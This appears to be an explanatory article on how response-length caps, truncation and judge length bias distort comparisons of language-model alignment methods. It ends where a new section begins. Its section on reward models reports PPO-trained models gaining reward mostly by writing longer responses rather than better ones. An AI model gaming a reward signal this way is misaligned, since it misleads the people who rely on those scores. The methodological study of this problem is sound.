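# How limits on response length distort comparisons of AI alignment methods

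## What a generation cap is and why small experiments use one

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Alignment methods change such a model, or the way software generates text from it, to make its responses more helpful or less harmful. Researchers compare these methods by giving each version of the model the same prompts and scoring the responses. Many researchers, especially those working with one or two graphics cards, stop every response at a generation cap, a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and score whatever text exists at that point. The cap can change the scores and sometimes the ranking of the methods. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. The evidence for open-ended conversation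 is more limited and more often indirect.

### How a response ends

A model produces one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random, weighted by probability. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which a model learns to emit when a response is complete. According to Hugging Face's guide *Text generation*, generation continues until the model emits that token or the output reaches a preset length.

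The experimenter sets the cap. In Transformers, a widely used software library, the setting is max_new_tokens, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* defines as the maximum number of tokens to generate, not counting the prompt. In vLLM, a program for running models at high speed, it is max_tokens. If the experimenter forgets the setting, a default cap may apply. In vLLM's source code, the default for a completions request is 16 tokens, about a dozen words.

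The cap is not part of the prompt, so the model has no information about it. The probabilities at the fiftieth token are the same whether the cap is 64 or 32,768 tokens. A truncated response, meaning one that ended because it reached the cap, is therefore the opening of the longer response the model would otherwise have written, with no hurried conclusion added to fit the cap.

Software records whether a response ended naturally or reached the cap. Google Cloud's interface returns the label STOP for a natural end and MAX_TOKENS when the response reached the limit. vLLM attaches a field named finish_reason to each output, with the value "length" for a response that ran out of room. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Output truncated without reason*, "length" also appears when the prompt and response together fill the model's context window, the most text the model can handle at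 once, however high the cap is. Counting the labels over a whole test set gives the truncation rate, the share of responses that the cap cut off. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, uses this rate as the main check on a score that looks suspiciously low.

### What length costs

Each token requires another pass through the model, so a 1,000-token response takes roughly ten times as long to generate as a 100-token one. The actual ratio is somewhat higher, because the model uses all the earlier tokens to compute each new one.

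Memory use also grows with response length. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the software stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, for each layer. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. Generating 32 responses at once therefore takes 512 MiB at a length of 128 tokens, 4 GiB at 1,024, and 32 GiB at 8,192. The model's weights take another 16 GB or so, and the prompts need storage too. GPUs used for research commonly have 40 or 80 GB of memory.

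Generation takes even longer with methods that draw many responses per prompt. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) studied ways of steering a model while it generates, without retraining it. The baseline drew 1,024 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model (a model trained to score responses) rated highest. On a single 40 GB card, a batch of 32 responses of exactly 128 tokens took 7.68 seconds. At that rate, 1,024 responses take about four minutes, and the study's 1,000 test prompts take nearly three days for each of its twelve combinations of model, dataset and reward model. Kanai and colleagues ran most of the work on faster cards, so the real total was lower, but responses ten times as long would still have taken at least ten times as long to generate. A short cap is the easiest way to reduce that time. Using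 fewer prompts, fewer samples or a smaller model would also reduce it, but each of those weakens the experiment in a way that readers notice more easily.

### The methods and the measures

Six methods recur in the comparisons that follow.

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses, token by token. People or a stronger model write the examples, and most alignment pipelines begin with this stage.
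- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. It needs no separate reward model.
- SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, uses the same kind of pairs but drops the frozen copy. It compares the average log-probability per token instead of the total, which would otherwise depend heavily on how long each response is.
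- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several responses to one prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) also starts from several responses per prompt. A checker throws out the wrong ones, and the model then trains on the rest as in supervised fine-tuning.
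- Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's weights alone. The model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the winner.

Researchers measure the results in three main ways. They use checked accuracy when a program can compare the final answer with a known one, as in mathematics, or run the code the model wrote. A judge score is a grade, often from 1 to 10, that a second language model gives to a response. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge rates one system's response better than another's, with ties counting half. In one comparison by Kanai and colleagues, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, rated the response from their new method better 51.3% of the time and the best-of-n response better 42.0% of the time, with draws in the other 6.7%. Counting each draw as half a win gives the new method a win rate of about 54.7%. Because judges tend to rate longer responses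 higher than their content warrants, some benchmarks add a length-controlled win rate, which is a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long.

### The caps that researchers choose

Three recent studies show how much the settings vary. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often aligned models give essentially the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Kanai and colleagues, discussed above, worked on reward-guided decoding. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO, SimPO and a new DPO variant on reasoning models, which write out their working at length (the reasoning trace) before the final answer.

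| Cap (tokens) | Study | Use | Reason given for the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Liu | Ten samples for each of 790 factual questions | None |
| 128 | Kanai and colleagues | Responses to conversational prompts | None |
| 1,024 | Kanai and colleagues | Extra run on programming problems | To test the method on long output |
| 8,192 | Zhu and colleagues | Two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard | None |
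| 32,768 | Zhu and colleagues | Six mathematics benchmarks | To leave room for extended reasoning |

The largest cap is about 800 times the smallest. None of the three studies gives computing limits as the reason for its cap, so the account of motives above is partly inference. The inference is fairly safe for Kanai and colleagues, who attribute nearly every related choice to limited resources. They cut the test set to 1,000 prompts for that reason, and they shortened the prompts after running out of memory. For the run at 1,024 tokens, they replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 7-billion-parameter one because long outputs took too much memory. They do not explain why they chose the 128-token cap. Their method adds a separate adjustment to the model's internal state at each token position, up to the maximum generation length, so the cap also sets the size of the search.

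It is less clear that Liu, an independent researcher, chose a short cap to save computation. Liu ran all the experiments on one Apple M4 Pro computer with 64 GB of memory. Ten samples for each of 790 questions make 7,900 responses, or at most 316,000 tokens under a cap of 40, and a cap of 400 would have allowed ten times as many. Saving computation is therefore a plausible motive, but Liu may equally have thought 40 tokens were enough for a short factual answer. When Liu reran parts of the study at 100 and 200 tokens, the measured repetition fell.

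### How long responses run without a tight cap

Whether a cap of 40 or 128 tokens is short depends on how long the model's responses would be without it. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, at increasing caps. With the reasoning trace switched off, the cap cut short 99.1% of responses at 128 tokens, 59.2% at 256, 3.0% at 512 and 0.2% at 1,024. The median response was therefore between 256 and 512 tokens long.

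Small caps also cut off answers to short factual questions. When Liu put 50 such questions to the larger Qwen3-14B, again without a reasoning trace, responses averaged 27 words at a cap of 40 tokens, 69 words at 100 and 115 words at 200. The ratio of words to allowed tokens is nearly the same at the first two caps, which suggests that they cut off nearly every response. The ratio is lower at 200, so some responses were finishing on their own by then. At the earlier ratio, 115 words is about 170 tokens, and the average without a cap must be higher, since the 200-token cap still cut off the longest responses. A cap of 40 tokens therefore keeps perhaps the first quarter of a typical answer.

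Neither task is everyday chat, which includes requests for essays and working programs that need more text than a request for a fact. These figures are better used as a rough lower estimate of the length of ordinary assistant responses than as an average.

Reasoning models need even more room because their reasoning trace usually counts toward the cap. Zhu and colleagues sampled three such models with the trace on and off. Outputs with the trace were 1.86 to 3.17 times as long on average, and the trace took up 55% to 64% of the tokens. In a run by Verma with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B used its entire 256-token cap on the trace and on average wrote no answer text.

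### Four limits that go by similar names

A paper that reports "short responses" or a "maximum length" may mean any of four things, and they have different effects.

If a model would normally take 300 tokens to explain why the sky is blue, a generation cap of 60 tokens cuts the explanation off after the first fifth, perhaps just as it reaches the scattering of light. The software records that the response hit the limit.

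A request to be brief, such as "answer in two sentences", is part of the prompt, so it influences the model from the first token. The model can plan a different explanation that fits, and it normally ends the response with an end-of-sequence token. Nothing prevents it from exceeding the requested length, though. An experimenter can combine a request with a cap by asking for a short answer and setting the cap comfortably above the requested length, so that it cuts off only runaway responses.

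Developers can train a model to write concisely even when the prompt doesn't mention length, either with short example responses or with a reward that shrinks as the response grows. A low cap does such a model little harm. This matters when comparing alignment methods, because one method may produce a model that writes short responses and another may produce one that writes long responses. A cap of 128 tokens could then leave most of the first model's responses whole and cut off nearly all of the second's.

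The fourth is a limit on the text used in training. Training software usually has a maximum sequence length and shortens or drops examples that exceed it. Zhu and colleagues trained with a maximum of 4,096 tokens and evaluated with caps of 8,192 and 32,768, so no single "maximum length" describes their study. In GRPO and RFT, a generation cap also applies to the responses the model writes during training, and an answer that is cut off may earn no reward. These limits can change what the model learns, and raising the cap at evaluation does not undo that.

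## How cutting responses off changes a score

A generation cap splits the responses to a test set into two groups: those that ended on their own and those that the cap cut off. The score for the whole set is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by their sizes:

score = (finished share × score of finished responses) + (truncated share × score of truncated responses)

A method's overall score is a weighted average of its score on complete responses and its score on truncated ones. The weights are each group's share of the responses, so the weight on truncated responses is the truncation rate. This holds for both accuracy and a judge's average grade. A win rate compares two responses on each prompt, so it needs four terms instead of two, because the cap may cut off both responses, neither, only the first or only the second.

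In mathematics the final answer usually comes at the end, so a response that stops early often contains no answer to check. If every truncated response scores zero, the score is the share of responses that finish times the accuracy of those responses. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) use this product to work out why a model does badly. They tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a synthetic benchmark in which a model follows a long list of changes to several people's circumstances and then answers a question about one of them. The prompt and response together had to fit within 32,768 tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini had nearly the same accuracy, 75% and 76%. But Gemini's responses averaged 14,416 tokens against o4-mini's 6,232, and Gemini was usually right when it finished but often reached the token limit first. Many of the weaker models finished but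 gave wrong answers. Kaiser and colleagues chose the limit to suit the model with the smallest context window, and they warn that models with larger windows might finish more often under a limit suited to them.

### How the cap can put the wrong method first

Suppose that method A finishes 70% of its responses within the length cap and is right on 80% of those, while method B finishes 95% and is right on 65%. If truncated responses score zero, A scores 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% and B scores 0.95 × 0.65 ≈ 62%. B scores higher even though A is more accurate on the responses it finishes, because A's lower completion rate outweighs its higher accuracy.

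A higher cap lets unfinished responses continue and leaves finished ones unchanged, apart from random variation between runs. If truncation were unrelated to difficulty, A's unfinished responses would, once completed, be correct as often as its finished ones. A would then lead 80% to 65% under a cap high enough for both methods. Published comparisons do contain ranking changes like this.

However, the results at the short cap can't establish that A would win. With a long enough limit, A's score is 56% plus 30% times the share of its truncated responses that would have ended correctly. If B gets 65% of its own truncated responses right, its score is 65%, and A must get more than 30% of its truncated responses right to overtake B. The assumption about B matters less because B has so few truncated responses. A needs 19% if B gets none of them right and 36% if B gets them all right.

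### Why truncated responses tend to be the harder ones

Truncation is usually related to difficulty. Hard problems take more steps, and a model that has made a mistake often writes more as it tries again. Kaiser and colleagues found that, excluding truncated responses, wrong responses were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran eight open models on five benchmarks, capping every response at 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the cap cut off fewer than 1% of each model's responses. On AIME, a much harder American school competition, it cut off between 0.3% and 11.4%, depending on the model. Within MATH-500, wrong responses also tended to be longer. When one right and one wrong response from the same model were picked at random, the right one was shorter 84% to 93%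 of the time. On multiple-choice questions, that figure was lower, at 52% to 80%.

The finished responses are therefore an easier sample than the whole test set, and accuracy on them overstates what the method would score with enough length to finish every response. The overstatement tends to be larger for the method that has more responses cut off, so dividing each method's score by the share of its responses that finished tends to favor the wordier method.

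In the example, suppose 40% of each method's truncated responses would have been correct if completed. A would then score 68% and B about 64%, so A would still win, but by 4 points instead of 15. If only 20% would have been correct, B would stay slightly ahead.

### One model at seven caps

Verma's runs of Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K problems show how large the effect can be. Verma changed only the cap on response length, keeping the weights, prompts and scoring rule fixed and using greedy decoding with the reasoning trace off. The last two columns convert Verma's percentages into approximate numbers of responses.

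| Cap (tokens) | Truncation rate | Accuracy | Finished | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% | 0 | 18 |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% | 0 | 30 |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% | 12 | 64 |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% | 538 | 680 |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% | 1,279 | 1,214 |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% | 1,316 | 1,229 |

Raising the token cap increased accuracy by 93 points with no change in the model. Nearly all of the gain came between 128 and 512 tokens, where most responses end. On a subset of 512 problems, Verma compared each answer at 256 tokens with the answer at 1,024. With the larger cap, 197 wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong.

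In a second sweep, with caps of up to 4,096 tokens, accuracy reached a plateau. It was 93.25% at both 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 lengthened the average response only from 290 to 293 tokens. The average length would still have been a poor basis for choosing the cap, because a cap of 256, a little below the average, cut off more than half of the responses, and a cap of 512 still cut off 3%.

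#### Truncated responses that score

The table also shows that truncated responses are sometimes marked correct. At 64 tokens, no response finished, yet 30 were marked correct. At 256 tokens, there were about 142 more correct responses than finished ones, so at least 18% of the truncated responses were marked correct. Verma does not examine these responses. Some had probably stated the answer already and were restating or checking it when they reached the cap. In others, the last number before the cut may have matched the answer by chance.

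The score of a truncated response depends partly on the extraction rule, the code that picks the answer out of the text. Verma applied three such rules to one fixed set of responses, generated at a cap of 512. Accuracy was 90.4% for a rule that took the last number in the response and 87.9% for one that took the number after a special marker. It was 54.6% for a rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is", partly because that rule sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic. The cap cut off few of these responses, so it explains little of the spread. A tighter cap would cut off more responses, and the first two rules treat those differently. The last-number rule returns an answer if the text contains any number, while the marker rule returns nothing if the response ends before the marker.

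#### A rough check on difficulty

When the limit rose from 512 to 1,024 tokens, about 37 more responses finished, but the number of correct answers rose by only 15. This suggests that about 41% of the additional responses were correct, compared with about 95% of those that finished within 512 tokens. The problems that needed longer responses may have been harder.

Both figures assume that truncated responses earned no credit at 512 tokens. If some did, the late finishers were more accurate than 41%, but about half of the 40 truncated responses would need to have earned credit to close the gap. The bias hardly affects the total at 512 tokens because so few responses were unfinished. The effect could have been large at 256 tokens, where 59% of responses were truncated.

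#### When the reasoning trace takes the whole cap

Verma's run with the reasoning trace on was 8.4% accurate, compared with 51.55% with the trace off at the same 256-token cap. The trace used up the whole cap, so no responses finished. The simple product would therefore predict a score of zero, and all of the 8.4% came from truncated responses.

Verma's total cap of 256 tokens left the model much less room for an answer when it reasoned first, which probably explains why its GSM8K score was 43 points lower with reasoning. Althoubi ran the same model with a cap of 32,768 tokens and found that reasoning helped. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 95.7% with the trace and 84.5% without it, and on AIME it was 72.2% and 19.4%. These benchmarks differ from Verma's, but GSM8K is easier than either, and it is hard to believe that reasoning hurts the model so badly on grade-school problems while helping it on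 competition mathematics.

### A hard cap is no substitute for a concise model

In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether a short cap fairly measures how well a model can do with few tokens. They ran Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning trace on, on four mathematics benchmarks at caps of 8,192 and 2,048 tokens. They then compared it with two versions of the same model that they had trained to reason more briefly.

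Both training methods are variants of GRPO. They use the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens to separate passages that probably contain the argument from passages that are probably filler. When a response exceeds a length target, both methods discourage the filler. One changes the term that normally keeps the model close to its starting point, and the other changes the credit that individual tokens receive in correct responses.

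| Qwen3-4B version | Cap | Mean length | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,192 | 6,132 | 30.0% | 92.0% | 72.3% | 55.4% | 62.4% |
| Original | 2,048 | 2,018 | 10.0% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 26.2% | 31.9% |
| Trained, changed anchor term | 8,192 | 1,886 | 33.3% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 56.1% | 61.0% |
| Trained, changed token credit | 8,192 | 2,026 | 30.0% | 90.2% | 71.1% | 58.1% | 62.3% |

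The hard cap cut off 93.3% of the original model's responses and halved its average accuracy, because the model still began the same long solutions as before. The trained versions used about as many tokens on average as the capped model but lost almost no accuracy. They had learned to reach an answer sooner.

The comparison is not quite even, because Zeng and colleagues matched the average response length but not the cap. The trained versions could still use up to 8,192 tokens on a difficult problem, and their AIME responses averaged 2,253 and 2,532 tokens. A hard cap of 2,048 would have cut some of those off too, so the gap of about 30 points is probably larger than it would be under a common cap. The gap is unlikely to disappear, since the trained versions averaged fewer than 1,400 tokens on MATH-500.

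With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the original model and the second trained version score about the same, at 62.4% and 62.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the trained version would probably score much higher, and a researcher might conclude that it is better at mathematics. The higher score would be a real advantage for a product that has to stop at 2,048 tokens, but it would come from shorter responses, not from any difference in what the models can solve.

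The 31.9% is also much higher than the simple product allows. Only 6.7% of the responses finished, so if truncated responses had all scored zero, the average could not have been much above 7%. Most of the correct answers must have come from truncated responses. Zeng and colleagues do not explain this, but one of their printed examples suggests how it happens. Qwen3-4B boxed its answer at the end of the reasoning trace, then wrote out the whole solution again for the user and boxed the answer a second time. If the cap cuts off the second version, the checker can still find the first box.

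Other responses are cut off just before they finish. In another example, the larger Qwen3-8B had to count the integer solutions of an equation, which has 117. It found the right factorization early, then went over its cases again and again. It had just worked out 117 and was writing its conclusion when it reached the 8,192-token cap, so the text ended with "answer is 11". The checker found no boxed answer and marked the response wrong. A version trained for brevity solved the same problem in 1,897 tokens.

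### Responses that would never finish

A higher cap would have let that response finish, but it would not help every truncated response. A model sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase or a calculation without emitting an end-of-sequence token, and it continues until it reaches the limit, however high that is.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained several versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to write at different lengths. The versions with the longest responses were less accurate than those with medium-length responses. To check whether truncation was the cause, they doubled the evaluation limit from 32K to 64K tokens. The drop in accuracy remained, and the truncation rates stayed about the same, so most responses that exceeded 32K tokens also exceeded 64K. The paper does not say what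 those responses contained. They were probably loops of repeated text, though some may have been very long attempts at a hard problem.

Kaiser and colleagues provide more direct evidence of repetition. On CogniLoad, the truncated responses of several open models ended with many repeated short sequences. The researchers also compressed the reasoning traces with a standard file-compression program, since repetitive text compresses to a smaller size. The traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that Nohara and colleagues later trained further, were especially compressible. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the same model reached the length limit on 85.9% of the problems. That figure alone doesn't prove looping, because the puzzles may also have needed more text than the limit allowed.

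Responses stuck in loops would never finish, so a truncation rate above zero doesn't always mean the cap is too low. As the cap rises, responses that only needed more room finish, but the loops remain. The truncation rate then levels off above zero, and accuracy can plateau while some responses are still hitting the cap. It is fair to score a loop as zero, since a user with a higher limit would get no answer either, but it is unfair to do the same to the unfinished "117", which was cut off by the experimenter's cap.

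A single run at one cap can't distinguish responses that loop from those that only need more room, but a second run at twice the cap often can. When Verma doubled the cap from 256 to 512 tokens, the truncation rate fell from 59.2% to 3.0%, so nearly all of the truncated responses had only needed more room. Most of the responses that Nohara and colleagues cut off at 32K tokens still hadn't finished by 64K. Checking for loops this way takes a lot of compute, because a looping response always uses the whole cap. A loop stopped at 64K tokens uses as many tokens as about 220 of Verma's average GSM8K responses.

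## Why judges favor longer responses and how a cap interferes

A program can't check the quality of an essay or a piece of advice, so for open-ended requests like these, researchers ask a judge which of two responses is better. Judges often pick the longer one. Sometimes the longer response is better because it contains more of what the user wanted, but judges may also give credit for length itself, which is called length bias. A generation cap shortens responses, so it can remove this undeserved credit, useful content or both, and the win rate alone doesn't show which.

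### Length bias in human preferences and reward models

Length bias can begin in the preference pairs that methods such as DPO learn from. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three datasets of these pairs: WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions; Stack, where the labels came from upvotes on technical forums; and RLCD, where a language model wrote a good and a bad reply to each chat prompt. In all three, the longer response was preferred somewhat more often than chance. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency across 14 preference datasets and 10 reward models.

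Reward models trained on such data can turn a slight preference for longer responses into a strong one. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, had it score eight responses to the same prompt and measured how closely the scores followed length. They then trained language models against these reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method.

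| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, responses of similar length received almost the same reward after training as before, so nearly all of the improvement in reward came from longer responses.

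The reward models probably relied on length because they learned little else from most pairs. In a typical pair, the two responses received nearly the same score. When the scores differed clearly, the longer response usually scored higher, and this was also true of most of the models' confident mistakes. Balancing the data so that longer responses were preferred no more often than shorter ones helped only in some cases. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between length and score but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. The bias also depends on what the labels measure. A reward model trained on harmlessness labels gave slightly higher scores to shorter responses, perhaps because a brief refusal is often harmless.

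Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A panel of LLM judges preferred the resulting models to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with the ordinary reward models. These wins don't establish that the judges considered only length, because training for length also changed what the model wrote. When the researchers sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rate on WebGPT was only 48%, even though these responses were longer than those of the length-trained model.

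### Which judges reward padding

An early test of LLM judges separated the effect of padding from that of content. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 responses that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

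Those judges are now outdated, but some later ones still favor padded responses. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one, so a positive score means a preference for length.

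| Judge | Score on expanded pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

The score for Claude Sonnet 4 amounts to a net difference of six pairs, which could be chance. The gap between its score and Llama's is much less likely to be chance. If a short cap lowers a wordy method's win rate under a Llama judge, the method may have lost an advantage that came from padding. Padding gave almost no advantage under GPT-4o in this test, so a similar drop there would more likely come from missing content or from the abrupt ending.

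#### Length and information

Padding tests hold the information in a response fixed, but longer responses normally contain more information. In the 2025 version of their paper, Hu and colleagues divide the quality a judge perceives into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and tends to rise with length. They measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information the response contains that the prompt does not already determine.

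To separate the two, the researchers varied the instructions to GPT-4 and had GPT-4 judge the results against its ordinary responses. Responses repeated three times were longer but no more informative, and their win rate fell below 50%. Illogical or toxic responses with about as much information as the ordinary ones also lost. Asking for detail raised the win rate to 65.8%, and asking for brevity lowered it to 16.0%. On this account, GPT-4 favors information, and longer responses win mainly because they contain more of it.

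People had similar preferences. In a study with 25 participants from the technology industry, the detailed responses won 61.6% of comparisons and the concise ones 10.8%. GPT-4's figures were only four or five points higher. The human raters therefore shared most of GPT-4's preference for long responses in this experiment, and a cap that removed that preference would make the evaluation less like their judgment. GPT-4 had resisted padding in the test by Zheng and colleagues, so the agreement with human raters may not carry over to judges that padding influences more.

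### Why DPO lengthens responses and what SimPO changes

Length bias distorts comparisons more when methods produce responses of different lengths. DPO often makes responses longer, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a small model, Pythia 2.8B, on chat dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 vs. 75.7 tokens for dialogue, 37.9 vs. 35.2 for summaries), but the trained models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data.

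The explanation lies in what Park and colleagues call the implicit reward. For any response, DPO training defines a score:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the frozen starting model)

The setting β controls how far the trained model may move from the starting one. DPO's score for a response had little or no relation to length on the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in scores on new responses that the trained model wrote. DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, so nothing in the data corrected the high scores of responses much longer than any in the set.

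The growth also came early. In one dialogue run, responses were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate under a GPT-4 judge peaked at that point. Park and colleagues then added a term to DPO that gives more weight to pairs whose preferred response is shorter, which kept responses much closer to their original length. Among runs with similar average lengths, the adjusted method had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. DPO lengthened responses less in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, where the mean rose from 59 to 68 tokens on RLCD, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 100 to 164 on WebGPT.

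SimPO handles length differently. If training compares total log-probabilities, it has to inflate the probability of a long preferred response to lift it above a short rejected one, because each extra token usually makes the total more negative. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, avoid this with a per-token average:

SimPO reward = (β ÷ number of tokens) × log-probability of the response

The correlation between response length and a trained model's average log-probability per token was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without division by response length. Without that division, a model based on Mistral-7B also produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

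SimPO's responses were longer than DPO's in three of the four training setups, by up to 26% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. A researcher therefore can't assume that a given cap will hurt DPO more, and has to measure the truncation rate of each trained model.

### The regression behind the length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo judges the tested model's response against a stored response from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length changes the raw win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

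Their correction, the length-controlled win rate, starts from a statistical model of the judge's verdicts. For each prompt, the model is:

chance that the tested model wins = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(Δ ÷ s) + ψ × γ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers approach 100%. The three terms inside it stand for the model, the length and the prompt.

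- θ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, the same for every prompt. It is negative for a weaker model.
- Δ is the length of the tested response minus the length of the baseline response, and s is the standard deviation of those differences over the whole test set. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so beyond a certain point extra length makes little further difference. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect, fitted separately for each tested model.
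- γ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard. The coefficient ψ is how much the tested model's results vary with that difficulty.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero, which removes the middle term, and average the predicted chances over all prompts. For example, suppose the last term is zero for a prompt, θ is −0.4 and φ is 0.8. If the tested response is longer by one standard deviation, the middle term adds about 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 55%, compared with 40% at equal length.

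With this correction, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% as the instructions about detail changed. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Correcting for length can also reverse the ranking of two alignment methods. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which uses total log-probability as its reward and often produced long responses. CPO had the higher raw win rate (28.8% vs. 24.9%), but DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate (26.8% vs. 23.8%).

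The length-controlled win rate still depends somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that, for a version of Llama-3-8B trained to obey length instructions, changing only the requested length moved this rate between 23% and 29%. Hu and colleagues object that the correction gave GPT-4's concise responses a win rate of 35.2%, far above the 10.8% they won with human raters. That comparison is not entirely fair, since the raters saw responses of unequal length and the regression estimates a result at equal length. But it does show that a length-controlled win rate is a poor guide to which of two actual responses people would choose.

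### Comparing responses of matched length

Hu and colleagues prefer to match the lengths before the judge sees the responses. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of GPT-4 reference responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, one for each range of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each tested response with the reference from the same range. On the concise, detailed and quality-focused responses in their human study, the judge's win rates differed from those of human raters by about one point on average.

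They used AdapAlpaca to ask how much of DPO's improvement came from length. They tested three sizes of Tulu 2, an open model, before and after DPO.

| Model size | Mean length before and after DPO (words) | Gain on AlpacaEval (points) | Gain on AdapAlpaca (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204, 283 | 4.73 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193, 277 | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184, 267 | 8.33 | 6.96 |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain remained after matching for length, so by the judge's ratings, DPO had made these models' responses better as well as longer.

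A simpler method sorts the comparisons by which response is longer. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues used it in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (2024) to evaluate a way of training models to follow written principles. They calculated one win rate for prompts where the trained model's response was longer than the starting model's and another for prompts where it was the same length or shorter, then averaged the two.

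### What a cap does to a length advantage

Most of what follows is inference from how the measures work, because these studies were not designed to test how a generation cap changes length bias.

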